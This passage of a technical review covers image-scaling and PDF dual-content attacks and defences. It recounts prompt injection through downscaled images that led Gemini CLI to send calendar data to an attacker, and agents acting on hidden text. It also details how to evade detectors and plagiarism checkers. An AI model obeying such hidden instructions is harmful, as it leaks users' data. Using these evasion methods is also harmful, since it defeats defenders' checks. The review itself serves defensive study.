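The most serious demonstration involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The testers connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, and used a default configuration that approved every tool call automatically. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The model received a downscaled version in which instructions were readable, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The user saw no preview of the smaller picture and no request for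 confirmation.

Trail of Bits also demonstrated scaling attacks on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio still showed the user the full-size picture. The firm's account describes stolen data only for Gemini CLI, but *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, claims in its abstract unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. Trail of Bits gave no success rates and reported no response from Google or Genspark, so an auditor has to test the current versions.

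To identify each product's resizer, the testers submitted checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and worked out the method from the distortions.

An attacker can also infer the input size. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to count the cells in a coloured grid. Most of these models cut a picture into square patches before processing it. When the cells' edges fall exactly between patches, each patch contains a single colour, and the model loses the cue it needs for counting. Its accuracy therefore drops at regular intervals as the cells grow, and the interval reveals the patch size.

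If a model first resizes every picture to a side length $S$, the grid has to sit on a larger blank canvas with side length $L$. For patches of side $P$, accuracy then drops every $PL/S$ pixels. On a canvas of 448 pixels, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped every 14 pixels, so $S/P$ was 32. Hu and colleagues then resized pictures in advance to each size that fit this ratio and checked which version produced the same answers as the originals. This pointed to an input of 512 pixels and patches of 16. They estimate that a small version of the experiment costs $10 to $50. The experiment doesn't identify the scaling method, so an attacker would still need something like the checkerboards to find it.

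Claude 3.7, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini appeared to process pictures close to their original size, which gives a scaling attack less opportunity to work. These are no longer the newest models, and the software around a model may shrink large uploads even if the model does not.

#### How often hidden text reaches the model

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured success rates with a different kind of image. They generated busy scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, in which the broad light and dark areas spell words. Shrinking the picture removes the fine texture and makes the words easier to read. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the text after downscaling but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The table gives the average for 300 images and four commercial models.

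| Side length after downscaling | Scaling ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Every picture started at 512 pixels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the scaling ratio from that of the final size. Few services would shrink a picture to 64 pixels, a setting Zhao and colleagues call a stress test, but a service that shrinks uploads from 4,096 pixels to 512 has the same ratio, 8. The low figures in the table don't show that such a service is safe. The study also measured only the models' output, so a person might have been able to read some of the text at full size.

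The same study placed the images on web pages visited by agents, which are models that can operate a website. The agent based on Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took a related action in only 4%, compared with 2.33% in the baseline condition. The GPT-4o agent reported the text in 30.33% of cases and took a related action in 3.67%, compared with 1.67% in the baseline condition. Over 300 images, that is five or six extra actions per agent. This is weak evidence of control over an agent, though a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can send many images.

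*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports much higher rates for an attack that adjusts the image after each response from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its result tables give 87% and 91% for two versions of the method, but its abstract gives 84.5%. The tests used only 20 images. The algorithm also shrinks each picture before the model receives it, so the results don't establish how Google's own resizer behaves. The paper reports fewer queries per trial than rounds of adjustment, although each round should require at least one query. These problems make the figures a poor basis for an auditor's risk estimate.

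#### Details that disappear before the model sees them

Resizing can also remove something that a person sees. Suppose a resizer averages four pixels, all with the value 200. If someone raises one to 250 and lowers its neighbour to 150, the average is still 200. A person may see a mark at full size, but the model receives the same numbers as it would without the mark.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, used this principle to build pairs of different pictures, such as one with three marks and one with two. They made 45 pairs for three open models, and the two pictures in every pair were identical after preprocessing. None of the 147 control attempts produced such a match. A model can't tell the pictures in a pair apart by reasoning longer or looking again.

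The attacker needs a suitable combination of scaling method and ratio. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 bicubic configurations, of which 17 allowed the construction, all at whole-number ratios. The technique was less effective on existing pictures. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable ratio and obtained 48 matching pairs, only eight of which had clearly legible marks. Averaging over every pixel does not prevent this effect. A system that checks scanned forms for small marks should therefore test whether they survive resizing.

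#### What the assistant is allowed to do

The harm an attacked image can do through an assistant depends heavily on the assistant's permissions. An assistant without tools can give a wrong answer, while one that can send email without asking can leak private data. The calendar theft depended on automatic approval, and the user could have stopped it if the assistant had asked for confirmation.

Such limits are still needed after the resizer is fixed. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes hiding instructions in images without relying on downscaling, by choosing the position, size and colour of the text. The best configuration succeeded in up to 64% of cases while keeping the text inconspicuous.

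### How the attack differs from an adversarial example

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), much of the weakness that adversarial examples exploit in vision-language models comes from the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. An attacker therefore needs access to the model or to similar models to develop the image.

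Hu and colleagues measured how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. They used three public vision models to alter 1,000 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, trying to make a commercial model name a chosen wrong object. The method succeeded on 78.5% of images with GPT-4o but only 13.5% with Claude 3.7.

The researchers then designed images for one commercial model at a time, accounting for its inferred resizing step and trying to make the attack fail on the other model. Success rose to 86.5% for GPT-4o and 18.5% for Claude. Knowing the resizing step seems to help with adversarial examples, because resizing distorts the small changes they rely on, but the attack on GPT-4o usually worked without that knowledge.

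| | Image-scaling attack | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | Input size and scaling method | The model, or similar models to develop the image on |
| Transfer to other models | Good if they receive the same downscaled image | Uneven: 78.5% for GPT-4o, 13.5% for Claude 3.7 |
| Effect of a different resizing step | Usually spoils the hidden picture | Distorts the changes and can lower the success rate |
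| Where the weakness lies | The resizer | The model |

A scaling attack transfers well between models because any competent model that receives the wolf image will classify it as a wolf. But a model with a different input size may receive something else, as with Lohn's sloth image.

The textured images of Zhao and colleagues don't fit either column. They selected their training images with one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the attack images succeeded in 54% to 63% of cases on each of the four commercial models. The scaling method also made little difference. In a separate test with 100 images, the success rate was 68% without a defence and 67% with area averaging. Area averaging doesn't help here because the words are already in each region's average brightness. A resizer that uses every pixel can therefore pass the test in the previous section and still reveal the text.

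## Preventing and detecting image-scaling attacks

A defender who controls the resizer should fix it before adding a detector. A resizer that uses every pixel spoils the attack whether or not anyone notices, while someone must decide what to do with each file a detector flags. Detection is still useful to operators who can't change the resizer, and to anyone who wants to find the attack images in a collection and trace who supplied them.

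### Resizers that use every pixel

Area scaling divides the original image into blocks, one for each output pixel, and averages each block. Suppose an attacker has prepared an image for nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 8 and, in an area where every pixel was 200, has changed one pixel in each block of 64 to 50. Area scaling returns (63 × 200 + 50) / 64, or about 198. At a ratio of 4, with one changed pixel in 16, it returns about 191. Only a faint trace of the target remains, and it is stronger at low ratios. In tests by Quiring and colleagues, such traces were too weak to make the network classify the image as the target, though they sometimes stopped it from classifying the image as the source.

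An attacker who knows about area scaling will target the block averages instead. Quiring and colleagues tried two methods. One spreads small changes across the block, and the other sets pixels to black or white one at a time until the average is right. Both produced the target image after downscaling in every case, but largely overwrote the source image. The second method changed around half of the pixels in most images, and 28% in the images most favourable to the attack.

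The researchers also measured how closely each attack image resembled its source, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that rises as two images become more alike. They counted scores above 25 as a strong match and scores below 15 as a failed attack. The two methods averaged 8.6 and 6.7. When the attacker could choose the best source for each target, the averages for the 100 best pairs rose to 16 and 12. Because 16 is above the cut-off for failure, the conclusion that those attacks failed depends on the researchers' own inspection of the images. They found the target visible every time.

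Antialiasing keeps the shape of the bilinear or bicubic kernel but widens it as the scaling ratio grows. When a row shrinks to a quarter of its length, a widened bilinear kernel covers eight pixels, with weights of 1/32, 3/32, 5/32, 7/32, 7/32, 5/32, 3/32 and 1/32. The largest of these is less than the 1/4 that area scaling gives each of four pixels. The kernels also overlap, so the attacker has to compensate for side effects, as described earlier for Pillow.

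Quiring and colleagues designed an attack specifically for Pillow. It could change two pixels freely, as in the successful attacks on OpenCV, and the others by at most 10 brightness levels. At ratios between 4 and 5, it worked for none of 120 image pairs with bilinear scaling and for one of 120 with bicubic scaling, and that image showed obvious traces of the target.

Lohn measured how antialiasing affects the accuracy of image classifiers. He took 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and resized them in TensorFlow with and without antialiasing. He also hid a second picture in each, designed to appear when the image is resized to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception V3 classifier. The table shows how often each classifier's first answer was the correct label for the full-size picture.

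| Images and resizer | Inception V3 (299 pixels) | VGG16 (224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default | 86.9% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary, antialiasing | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| Attacked, default | 0.2% | 34.3% |
| Attacked, antialiasing | 82.1% | 67.7% |

Antialiasing lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blurring, and reduced recognition of the hidden picture to chance. The VGG16 column also shows that an attack aimed at one input size can halve the accuracy of a model with a different input size, even though that model almost never recognises the hidden picture. Lohn warns that antialiasing can be orders of magnitude slower on large images. He did not test attacks adapted to antialiasing, so the Pillow experiment is the better evidence on those.

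### Rebuilding the pixels that the resizer reads

Some operators have to keep a vulnerable resizer, for instance because changing it would lower the accuracy of a model they can't retrain. For them, Quiring and colleagues developed two filters that run before the resizer and replace only the pixels it will read. The median filter works as follows:

1. From the scaling method and the two image sizes, it computes which pixels the resizer reads.
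2. Around each of these pixels, it places a window twice as wide and twice as high as the scaling ratio.
3. It ignores every pixel in the window that the resizer reads, because the attacker may have altered those too.
4. It replaces the central pixel with the median of the remaining values, meaning the middle value when they are sorted.

At a ratio of 4, the window contains 64 pixels, of which a nearest-neighbour resizer reads four. If the attacker sets those four to 50 in an area where the pixels are 200, the median of the other 60 is still 200, so the resizer receives 200. To keep the value at 50, the attacker would also have to darken about half of the other 60 pixels, which a person would notice.

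Fewer changes are enough if the window already contains a range of values. Suppose the sorted values are 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 160, 190 and 200, and the attacker wants a median of 180. The attacker can raise 140, 150 and 160 to 180. Quiring and colleagues prove that if windows don't overlap, no attack can succeed with fewer changes than this method requires. The windows in the filter they built overlap, so the evidence for that filter is experimental.

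The random filter uses the same windows but replaces each pixel with a randomly chosen neighbour. An attacker who alters a fifth of the neighbours controls only about a fifth of the output. The filter is faster but adds noise, and it can give different results for the same file.

When Quiring and colleagues ran ordinary attacks against the two filters, none produced the target class. The next table shows how often the network, VGG19, made the same prediction after filtering as it did for the unaltered picture.

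| Resizing method | Median, attack images | Median, ordinary images | Random, attack images | Random, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.6–100% | 99.0–99.6% | 88.1–89.3% | 89.1–90.4% |
| Bilinear | 100% | 98.9–99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7–98.0% |
| Bicubic | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 91.4–91.7% | 92.0–93.4% |

With nearest-neighbour scaling, the random filter changed the prediction for about one ordinary image in ten, although Quiring and colleagues call its effect on ordinary images a small loss.

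The median filter stopped attackers who knew about it unless they could change at least 40% of the pixels in each window, and the random filter required even more changes. Changing 20% already left clear traces. In a user study of the median filter with OpenCV at scaling ratios up to 5, participants spotted the attack in the vast majority of cases.

The median filter's running time grows with the size of the upload. For the phone photograph described earlier, each window contains about 960 pixels. With nearest-neighbour scaling to 224 by 224, the filter examines about 48 million values, four for every pixel in the photograph. The random filter picks one value for each of the 50,176 output pixels. On a server processor, both filters were much slower than nearest-neighbour scaling alone but took a little over a tenth of the time that VGG19 needed to process the image. If the model runs on faster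 hardware than the filter, the filter will take longer relative to the model.

### Whether these defences stop every variant

Quiring and colleagues claim that their filters prevent "all possible attack variants". The claim depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption behind using area scaling as a defense is that a person looks at the full-size image, since Quiring and colleagues count an attack as failed if it is visible. Attacks on area scaling always delivered the target image to the program. If nobody inspects the files, neither area scaling nor any other resizer stops an attacker from submitting a harmful picture.

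The filters also need the correct scaling method and output size. If the operator sets a filter for 224 pixels but the software resizes to 256 and then crops, the filter rebuilds the wrong pixels. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that even the right settings don't guarantee a minimum number of changes for every image, because the number depends on the pair of images and an attacker can look for a favourable pair.

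Finally, the hidden content has to depend on pixels that the resizer treats unequally. The textured images of Zhao and colleagues don't meet this condition, so area scaling failed to stop them.

#### A second resizer elsewhere

A safe resizer protects only the copy it produces. If another service fetches the original file and shrinks it with a vulnerable method, the attack still works. The full-size output of a median filter is also unsafe to pass on, because the filter rebuilds only the pixels used for one output size. A hidden image aimed at a second model with a different input size may survive almost intact.

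An image-scaling attack can also succeed when an image is resized twice, even if the first resizer is safe. Suppose a service shrinks an upload from 4,096 pixels to 1,024 by area scaling, and a library then shrinks it to 256 by nearest neighbour. The first step averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels into one pixel, and the second copies one in 16 of those pixels. An attacker can paint each block that the second step will use in a single colour, which averaging preserves. The attacker then controls the whole final image by changing at most 6.25% of the upload.

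The defence has to cover every step that shrinks the image. An operator who sends images to an outside service can first use area scaling to shrink them to that service's input size. If the size is correct, the service will not need to shrink them again.

#### A model trained with another resizer

A network trained on images from one resizer gets slightly blurrier or sharper input from a different one. Lohn's loss was two points, but it could be larger for other models and tasks, especially where small details matter. Quiring and colleagues warn that equal weighting can blur away structure that a network needs. If developers can retrain the model, they should use the new resizer in both training and production. Otherwise the median filter is safer, because it keeps the old resizer in place and at least 98.9% of predictions on ordinary images did not change.

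### Detecting an attack by comparing two versions

The oldest detection method, which Xiao and colleagues proposed, shrinks the image as the production system would, enlarges the result to the original size and compares it with the upload. This leaves an ordinary photograph blurred but recognisable, whereas it changes what an attack image shows, for example from a sheep to a wolf. The difficult part is choosing a comparison that distinguishes blur from a change of content.

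Xiao and colleagues suggested two ways to detect an attack by comparing a picture before and after scaling. The histogram check compares how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness levels. The colour-scattering check compares the average distance from the centre of the picture for pixels at each brightness level. Quiring and Rieck tested both on training pictures with a faint hidden overlay. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the histogram check caught 94.5% of attack images and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Neither reliably caught a small hidden backdoor trigger, because the rest of the picture stayed the same.

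Quiring and Rieck then defeated the histogram check. A histogram records how many pixels a picture has at each brightness level, but not where they are. A picture that is black on the left and white on the right has the same histogram as its mirror image. The attacker can therefore adjust the target's brightness levels until its histogram resembles the source's, and hide the adjusted target instead. Downscaling still changes the content, but hardly changes the histogram. The match isn't exact, so Quiring and Rieck let the attacker prepare many images and keep those that matched best. Detection fell sharply for both checks, while the poisoning attack remained almost as successful.

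#### Decamouflage

Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, combined three checks and flagged an image if at least two of them raised an alarm:

- Downscaling and upscaling, followed by a pixel-by-pixel comparison. They used either the mean squared error or SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure.
- A minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in its neighbourhood. Dark specks left by an attacker grow and become easier to measure.
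- A count of bright points in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns of each fineness occur in the picture. Most ordinary images had one bright point in the centre, and most attack images had several.

They chose thresholds using one collection of images and tested them on another, with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images. The times are for an ordinary desktop computer.

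| Check | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down- and upscaling, squared error | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 11 ms |
| Down- and upscaling, SSIM | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 137 ms |
| Minimum filter, squared error | 98.6% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 11 ms |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 99.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 174 ms |
| Count of bright points | 98.9% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3 ms |
| Majority vote | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | not given |

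The error columns follow the paper's definitions, but its recall figures match only if the columns are swapped, so it isn't certain which errors are misses and which are false alarms. A defender without sample attacks can set the thresholds using only ordinary images. With its threshold set to reject 1% of ordinary images, the squared-error check missed no attacks in the test.

The Decamouflage paper contains two mistakes that matter to anyone reimplementing the method. The published procedure flags an image when its SSIM score is at or above the threshold, but SSIM falls as two images diverge, so it should flag scores at or below the threshold. Kim and colleagues also report that the squared error separates attacks from ordinary images while PSNR doesn't, which is impossible because PSNR is calculated from the squared error and any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other. The cause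 may be an integer overflow, according to a later study. If a program subtracts eight-bit pixel values without converting them first, negative results wrap around to large positive ones.

### Looking for the grid that an attack leaves

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, the later study by Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), compares all of these checks with several new ones. Its frequency checks look for the grid that an attacker's changes form because a resizer reads pixels at regular intervals. If software shrinks an image from 1,792 pixels to 224, the grid has a point every eight pixels and repeats 224 times across the image. The frequency spectrum then has peaks at 224, 448, 672 and 896 repetitions.

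Because the defender knows both sizes, they can calculate where the peaks should be. A radiator grille also produces peaks, but usually in other places. The peak-spectrum check tests whether the spectrum is unusually strong near the expected positions. The peak-distance check finds the strongest point around each expected position and measures its distance from that position.

The same study also uses the median filter to detect attacks. The filter rebuilds the pixels that the resizer reads, and the rebuilt image is compared with the upload. Filtering removes the grid of altered pixels from an attack image but hardly changes an ordinary one.

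Detecting a small hidden trigger requires a more local comparison, so two further checks divide the picture into patches. One compares the patches after downscaling, and the other compares them at full size, using only the pixels that the resizer reads. Suppose 15 of 16 patches score 35 decibels when compared with their rebuilt versions and one scores 15. The average is 33.75, and the gap of 18.75 between the average and the lowest score reveals the attack.

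Quiring, Müller and Rieck tested OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow, with every threshold set for about 1% false alarms. They report accuracy on test sets in which half of the images were attacks. The share of attacks caught in the table below is calculated from their accuracy and false-alarm figures.

| Check | Whole picture replaced: caught | False alarms | Small trigger added: caught | False alarms |
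|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 0% | 63% | 1.2% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.8% | 0% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Median filter, compared by SSIM | 99.7% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Down- and upscaling, histogram | 98% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Down- and upscaling, PSNR or squared error | 98% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Patches at full size | 94% | 0.9% | 54% | 0.9% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 72% | 1.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
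| Down- and upscaling, SSIM | 54% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Colour scattering | 13% | 0.8% | 4% | 0.8% |
| Patches after downscaling | 0% | 0.1% | 53% | 1.7% |
| Decamouflage's count of bright points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patch checks classified at least three out of four test images correctly, but the paper describes this accuracy as the share of small triggers they caught. Half of the test images were ordinary and nearly all of those passed, so a check with 76% accuracy caught only a little over half of the attacks.

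Decamouflage's checks did much worse in the 2023 study than in Kim and colleagues' original tests. One likely reason is that the 2023 study kept only attacks that fooled the classifier and still resembled the source. Kim and colleagues describe no such selection, so their tests may have included clumsy attacks, which are easier to detect. The 2023 study did not retest the majority vote. But if the count of bright points never flags an attack, both of the other checks must flag it for the vote to catch it. The vote could therefore catch at most 72% of attacks when one of those checks is the minimum filter compared by SSIM.

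Combining better checks helped detect whole-picture attacks. A majority vote among four of them caught every attack without a false alarm. For small triggers, combining the peak-spectrum check with the full-size patch check caught 86% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, hardly better than the peak-spectrum check alone at a similar false-alarm rate.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than there are attacks. If one in 10,000 uploads is an attack, a million uploads contain 100 attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags about 10,000 harmless uploads. The rates of zero in the table come from fewer than 300 ordinary images, too few to rule out a true rate of around 1%. An operator should therefore test a detector on a large sample of their own traffic before letting it reject files automatically.

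### Detectors against an attacker who knows them

Quiring, Müller and Rieck also attacked their own frequency checks. They weakened the spectrum around the expected peaks to evade the peak-spectrum check, and added stronger peaks nearby to evade the peak-distance check.

| Check and type of attack | Detector's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum, whole picture | 99.9% | 63.1% | 83.7% |
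| Peak spectrum, small trigger | 87.1% | 48.5% | 77.4% |
| Peak distance, whole picture | 100% | 61.9% | 99.3% |
| Peak distance, small trigger | 81.0% | 33.0% | 82.7% |

About two-thirds of the images in these adaptive tests appear to have been attacks, so an accuracy of 33% means that the detector caught almost none. The peak-distance figures before the attack come from the earlier, evenly split test. Adding peaks removed some brightness and contrast from whole-picture attacks but left their content intact. Weakening the spectrum did more damage, turning the downscaled pictures into a mixture of source and target. To evade the peak-spectrum check, the attacker therefore had to accept an attack that was somewhat less successful and less well hidden.

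After simple JPEG compression at quality 50 (lower numbers mean stronger compression), the peak-spectrum check still detected whole-picture attacks with 96% accuracy, and only 24% of those attacks still worked. Attacks using small triggers still worked in 74% of cases, and the check's accuracy fell to 71%. Recompressing uploads therefore doesn't replace fixing the resizer.

The paper argues that the checks that compare pixels directly are robust, but doesn't test them with new attacks. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, so an attacker can't hide the target again at that stage. The median-filter check should be as robust as the filter itself, which withstood adaptive attacks. These arguments are convincing when the target differs strongly from the source, but less so for faint changes. When the researchers blended the target into the picture at 30% strength, the PSNR comparison was no longer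 on their list of methods with more than 60% accuracy, while the median-filter check still reached 93.5%. An attacker might evade the patch checks by spreading a trigger over several patches, a possibility the researchers left for future work.

Kim and colleagues did not test Decamouflage against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to evade the detector. They argue that bypassing three checks at once is hard, and they show several attack images that the detector missed but that commercial classifiers did not recognise as the target. Those images came from ordinary attacks, so they are little evidence of how well an adaptive attack could work.

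### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work examines text hidden in pictures for vision-language models. Zeeshan and Satti suggest checking whether a picture has the same content at several sizes, but leave this for others to develop. Zhao and colleagues built such a check, called ScaleGuard, for their textured images. It reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of the comparable clean images. After one round in which the attacker adapted to the defence, the success rate was 42.5% without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. Adapting made the attack weaker overall, but about a third of the attacks that would have worked still got past ScaleGuard. One round is a mild test because a real attacker can keep trying.

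Attacks can also use other conversion steps to show people and models different images, and a better resizer does not stop these attacks. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes an attack through gain maps, which tell a high-dynamic-range screen how much to brighten each part of a standard picture. A moderation system may correctly approve the standard picture while users with such screens see something else. The paper also mentions AlphaDog, an earlier attack that uses transparency so that the viewer sees the picture blended with a background while the model processes the underlying colours. An operator can address both attacks by removing the gain map, flattening the transparency, and sending the resulting image to both the model and the users.

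### Choosing between prevention and detection

Prevention should be the default, because the best filters and resizers have withstood adaptive attacks, while the strongest detectors have not. Detection is most useful when someone will investigate the alerts.

| System | Approach | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier whose developers can retrain it | Prevent | Use area scaling or antialiasing in training and production |
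| Classifier that nobody can retrain | Prevent | Test a safe resizer on ordinary images; if accuracy falls too far, keep the old one behind a median filter |
| Service with very tight time limits | Prevent | Limit upload dimensions; try the random filter only if the loss of accuracy is acceptable |
| Outside service with a known input size | Prevent | Shrink images by area scaling to that size before sending them |
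| Outside service with an unknown resizer | Detect | Run checks for the likely sizes and methods, and treat a pass as weak evidence |
| Content moderation | Both | Publish the copy that the filter checked, or check the full-size picture too; investigate repeat offenders |
| Training data from strangers | Both | Resize safely, and scan the original files with a frequency check and a median-filter or patch check |
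| Existing archive | Detect | Scan for every input size in use, then inspect flagged files and their suppliers |
| Assistant that reads images and uses tools | Both | Resize safely, compare what the model reads at several sizes, and require confirmation for consequential actions |

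## Finding where a PDF's visible text differs from its extracted text

A PDF gives an attacker more options than an image does, because one file can contain drawing commands, fonts, layers and several saved versions of the same page. Checking a PDF therefore takes more than one method. A program that searches for white letters will miss a masking font, and comparing a page with its extracted text can miss changes made to a contract after it was signed.

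### Ways for one PDF to carry two contents

| Method | What the attacker manipulates | Who gets different content |
|---|---|---|
| Masking font | The link between character codes and drawn shapes | A person and a text extractor |
| Hidden text | The visibility of additional text | A person and a text extractor |
| Viewer-dependent file | Parts of the file that programs interpret differently | People or programs using different software |
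| Content revealed after signing | Which of the stored contents the page displays | The signer and whoever opens the file later |

Like masking fonts, replacement text and scrambled drawing order, both described earlier, change how visible text is extracted from the file. With scrambled order, though, the extractor returns the same letters that are on the page in a different order, so a check that only counts letters misses the change. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* explains that the jumbled text evades detectors of AI-written text because they tend to classify unpredictable text as human-written.

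Hidden text adds to what the extractor returns, whereas a masking font replaces it. Besides the white, transparent, tiny or covered letters described earlier, an attacker can place text outside the visible page, put it on a layer that a viewer can switch off, or use PDF's invisible drawing mode, which places text without painting it.

Some of these methods also occur in files that aren't meant to deceive. Scanning software uses the invisible mode to lay searchable text over the picture of a page. Covered text is often a failed redaction, where someone drew a black box over a name and left the characters underneath. Even removing the characters may not be enough, since *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) found that the positions of the remaining letters can leak information about the missing ones.

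A search for tiny letters catches only carelessly hidden text. *IntraGuard* (2026) proposes that conference committees hide text in papers to deter reviewers from handing the papers to chatbots. It notes that miniature letters scattered over a page stand out by their size and coordinates. Its alternative, Layer Cake, measures the size and position of the ordinary text, then anchors the hidden text to suitable segments.

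Viewer-dependent files exploit differences in how programs read PDFs. If a damaged or deliberately malformed file contains two objects with the same number, one program may use the first and another the last. *CrackedPDFs* cites earlier research in which PDF readers and processing pipelines displayed or extracted the same document differently. An auditor who renders a suspicious file with one program therefore learns only what users of that program see.

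### Contracts that change after signing

A digital signature protects the bytes in the file at the time of signing. Later changes go at the end of the file as an incremental update, which leaves the signed bytes untouched. The PDF standard allows such updates because a contract may need a second signature or a comment, so PDF viewer software has to determine which additions are harmless.

Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, exploited this decision. Their attacker helps to draft a document and plants content that the signer cannot see. After the signing, the attacker appends an update that brings the planted content into view, and the signature still verifies. There are three variants:

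- **Hide.** A harmless element covers the attacker's text, and the update removes the cover.
- **Replace.** The update changes something that viewers regard as harmless, such as a font or the overlay on a form field. A new font could make a 1 look like a 9.
- **Hide-and-replace.** The file contains a second set of content that the viewer does not use at first. The update directs the viewer to it, which can exchange the entire document.

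Sixteen of the 29 PDF viewers tested, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, were vulnerable to shadow attacks. Vendors had already added defences against similar attacks from 2019. Some of those earlier attacks relied on malformed updates, but shadow attacks use well-formed ones. Mainka and colleagues reported the problems and retested fixes for some vendors, so the count doesn't describe current versions.

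To find a hide-and-replace attack, the auditor has to recover the version that the signature covers and compare it with the current one. Comparing the current page with its extracted text won't reveal the attack, because both contain the new content. A swapped font is easier to find by comparing the page with its text, since the page displays, for example, a 9 while the stored code still stands for a 1.

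### How a masking font works

Within one font, each code has exactly one shape, but several codes can share a shape. A single masking font can therefore make the codes "abcd" appear as "noon" by drawing a and d as n, and b and c as o.

A single font can make the codes "abcd" appear as "noon", but it can't do the reverse, because it would have to draw n as both a and d, and o as both b and c. The attacker needs two fonts, one that draws n as a and o as b, and another that draws o as c and n as d. The PDF then switches fonts in the middle of the word, which the format permits at any letter.

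The number of fonts that a document needs follows from its most overworked code. If $G(c)$ is the set of shapes that code $c$ has to display somewhere in the document, then

$$\text{fonts needed} = \max_c |G(c)|$$

In *Noroboto*, a 2026 test by the legal-software firm Tritium, the visible word "Maryland" extracted as "Delaware". Under the rule above, this takes two fonts, because the code for "e" has to appear once as "a" and once as "d", and the code for "a" has to appear once as "y" and once as "a". Each of the other codes needs only one shape.

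In a long document, the code for e may have to appear as almost every letter. For this case, Markwood and colleagues made one font for each shape, about 84 in total. Every code in the "k" font, for example, draws a k. To display "cat" where the extractor returns "dog", software sets the d in the "c" font, the o in the "a" font and the g in the "t" font. The same fonts work for any document that uses only those shapes. English text needs roughly 84 shapes, since 52 upper- and lower-case letters, ten digits and 22 punctuation marks and symbols would make that total.

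Differences in word length also make it harder to mask only selected words. An attacker who masks a whole document can ignore where the visible words begin and end. The blog post *Noroboto and the PDF that lied twice* describes a workaround for short passages. Its example page displays a settlement of $1,400,000, while the extracted text is $400 followed by characters that the receiving program discards.

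The count of 84 applies when the stored code itself determines the extracted letter. A ToUnicode table removes that limit because it can map two codes in the same font to n even if they draw different shapes. Pairing each of 84 extracted characters with each of 84 shapes takes 7,056 codes, and a large PDF font can hold up to 65,536. So one font can in principle mask a whole document, and a low number of embedded fonts is no reason to trust a file.

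A mask can also fail because the extractor identifies the right letter in another way. *Obfuscated PDF* reports that Acrobat Reader could still recover the text when only the mapping from codes to glyph names had changed, because the names were correct.

The change to the font can be as small as one number in a table, with the drawings of the characters left untouched. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a TrueType font finds a character's shape by adding an offset to its code. If the letter "a" has code 97 and an offset of −29, the font uses shape 68. If the digit "3", with code 51, is given an offset of 17, it also leads to shape 68, so the page displays an "a" in place of the "3". None of the 60 antivirus programs the researchers tried flagged their altered fonts, so a clean virus scan is no evidence that the text is genuine.

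### Ten papers with an inconspicuous plagiarism score

A plagiarism checker such as Turnitin compares the extracted text of a submission with documents it already has. A student who copies an article can replace the underlying text with gibberish and use a font that displays it as the article. One font is enough if each letter in the gibberish always stands for the same letter in the article.

This works too well, because ordinary writing shares common phrases with other documents and a similarity score of zero looks suspicious. Markwood and colleagues therefore left some of the text readable to raise the score. They tried three ways to choose it:

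- **By letter.** They stopped scrambling letters one at a time, in order of how common each is in the language. A word such as "tree" becomes readable to the checker only once t, r and e are all restored.
- **By common word.** They restored every occurrence of the most frequent word, then the next, until the score was high enough.
- **At random.** They gave each word the same chance of being scrambled and adjusted that chance.

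Markwood and colleagues applied these methods to ten published papers, aiming for a Turnitin score between 5% and 15%. They report in their abstract that the attack made Turnitin ineffective while producing small scores that looked natural.

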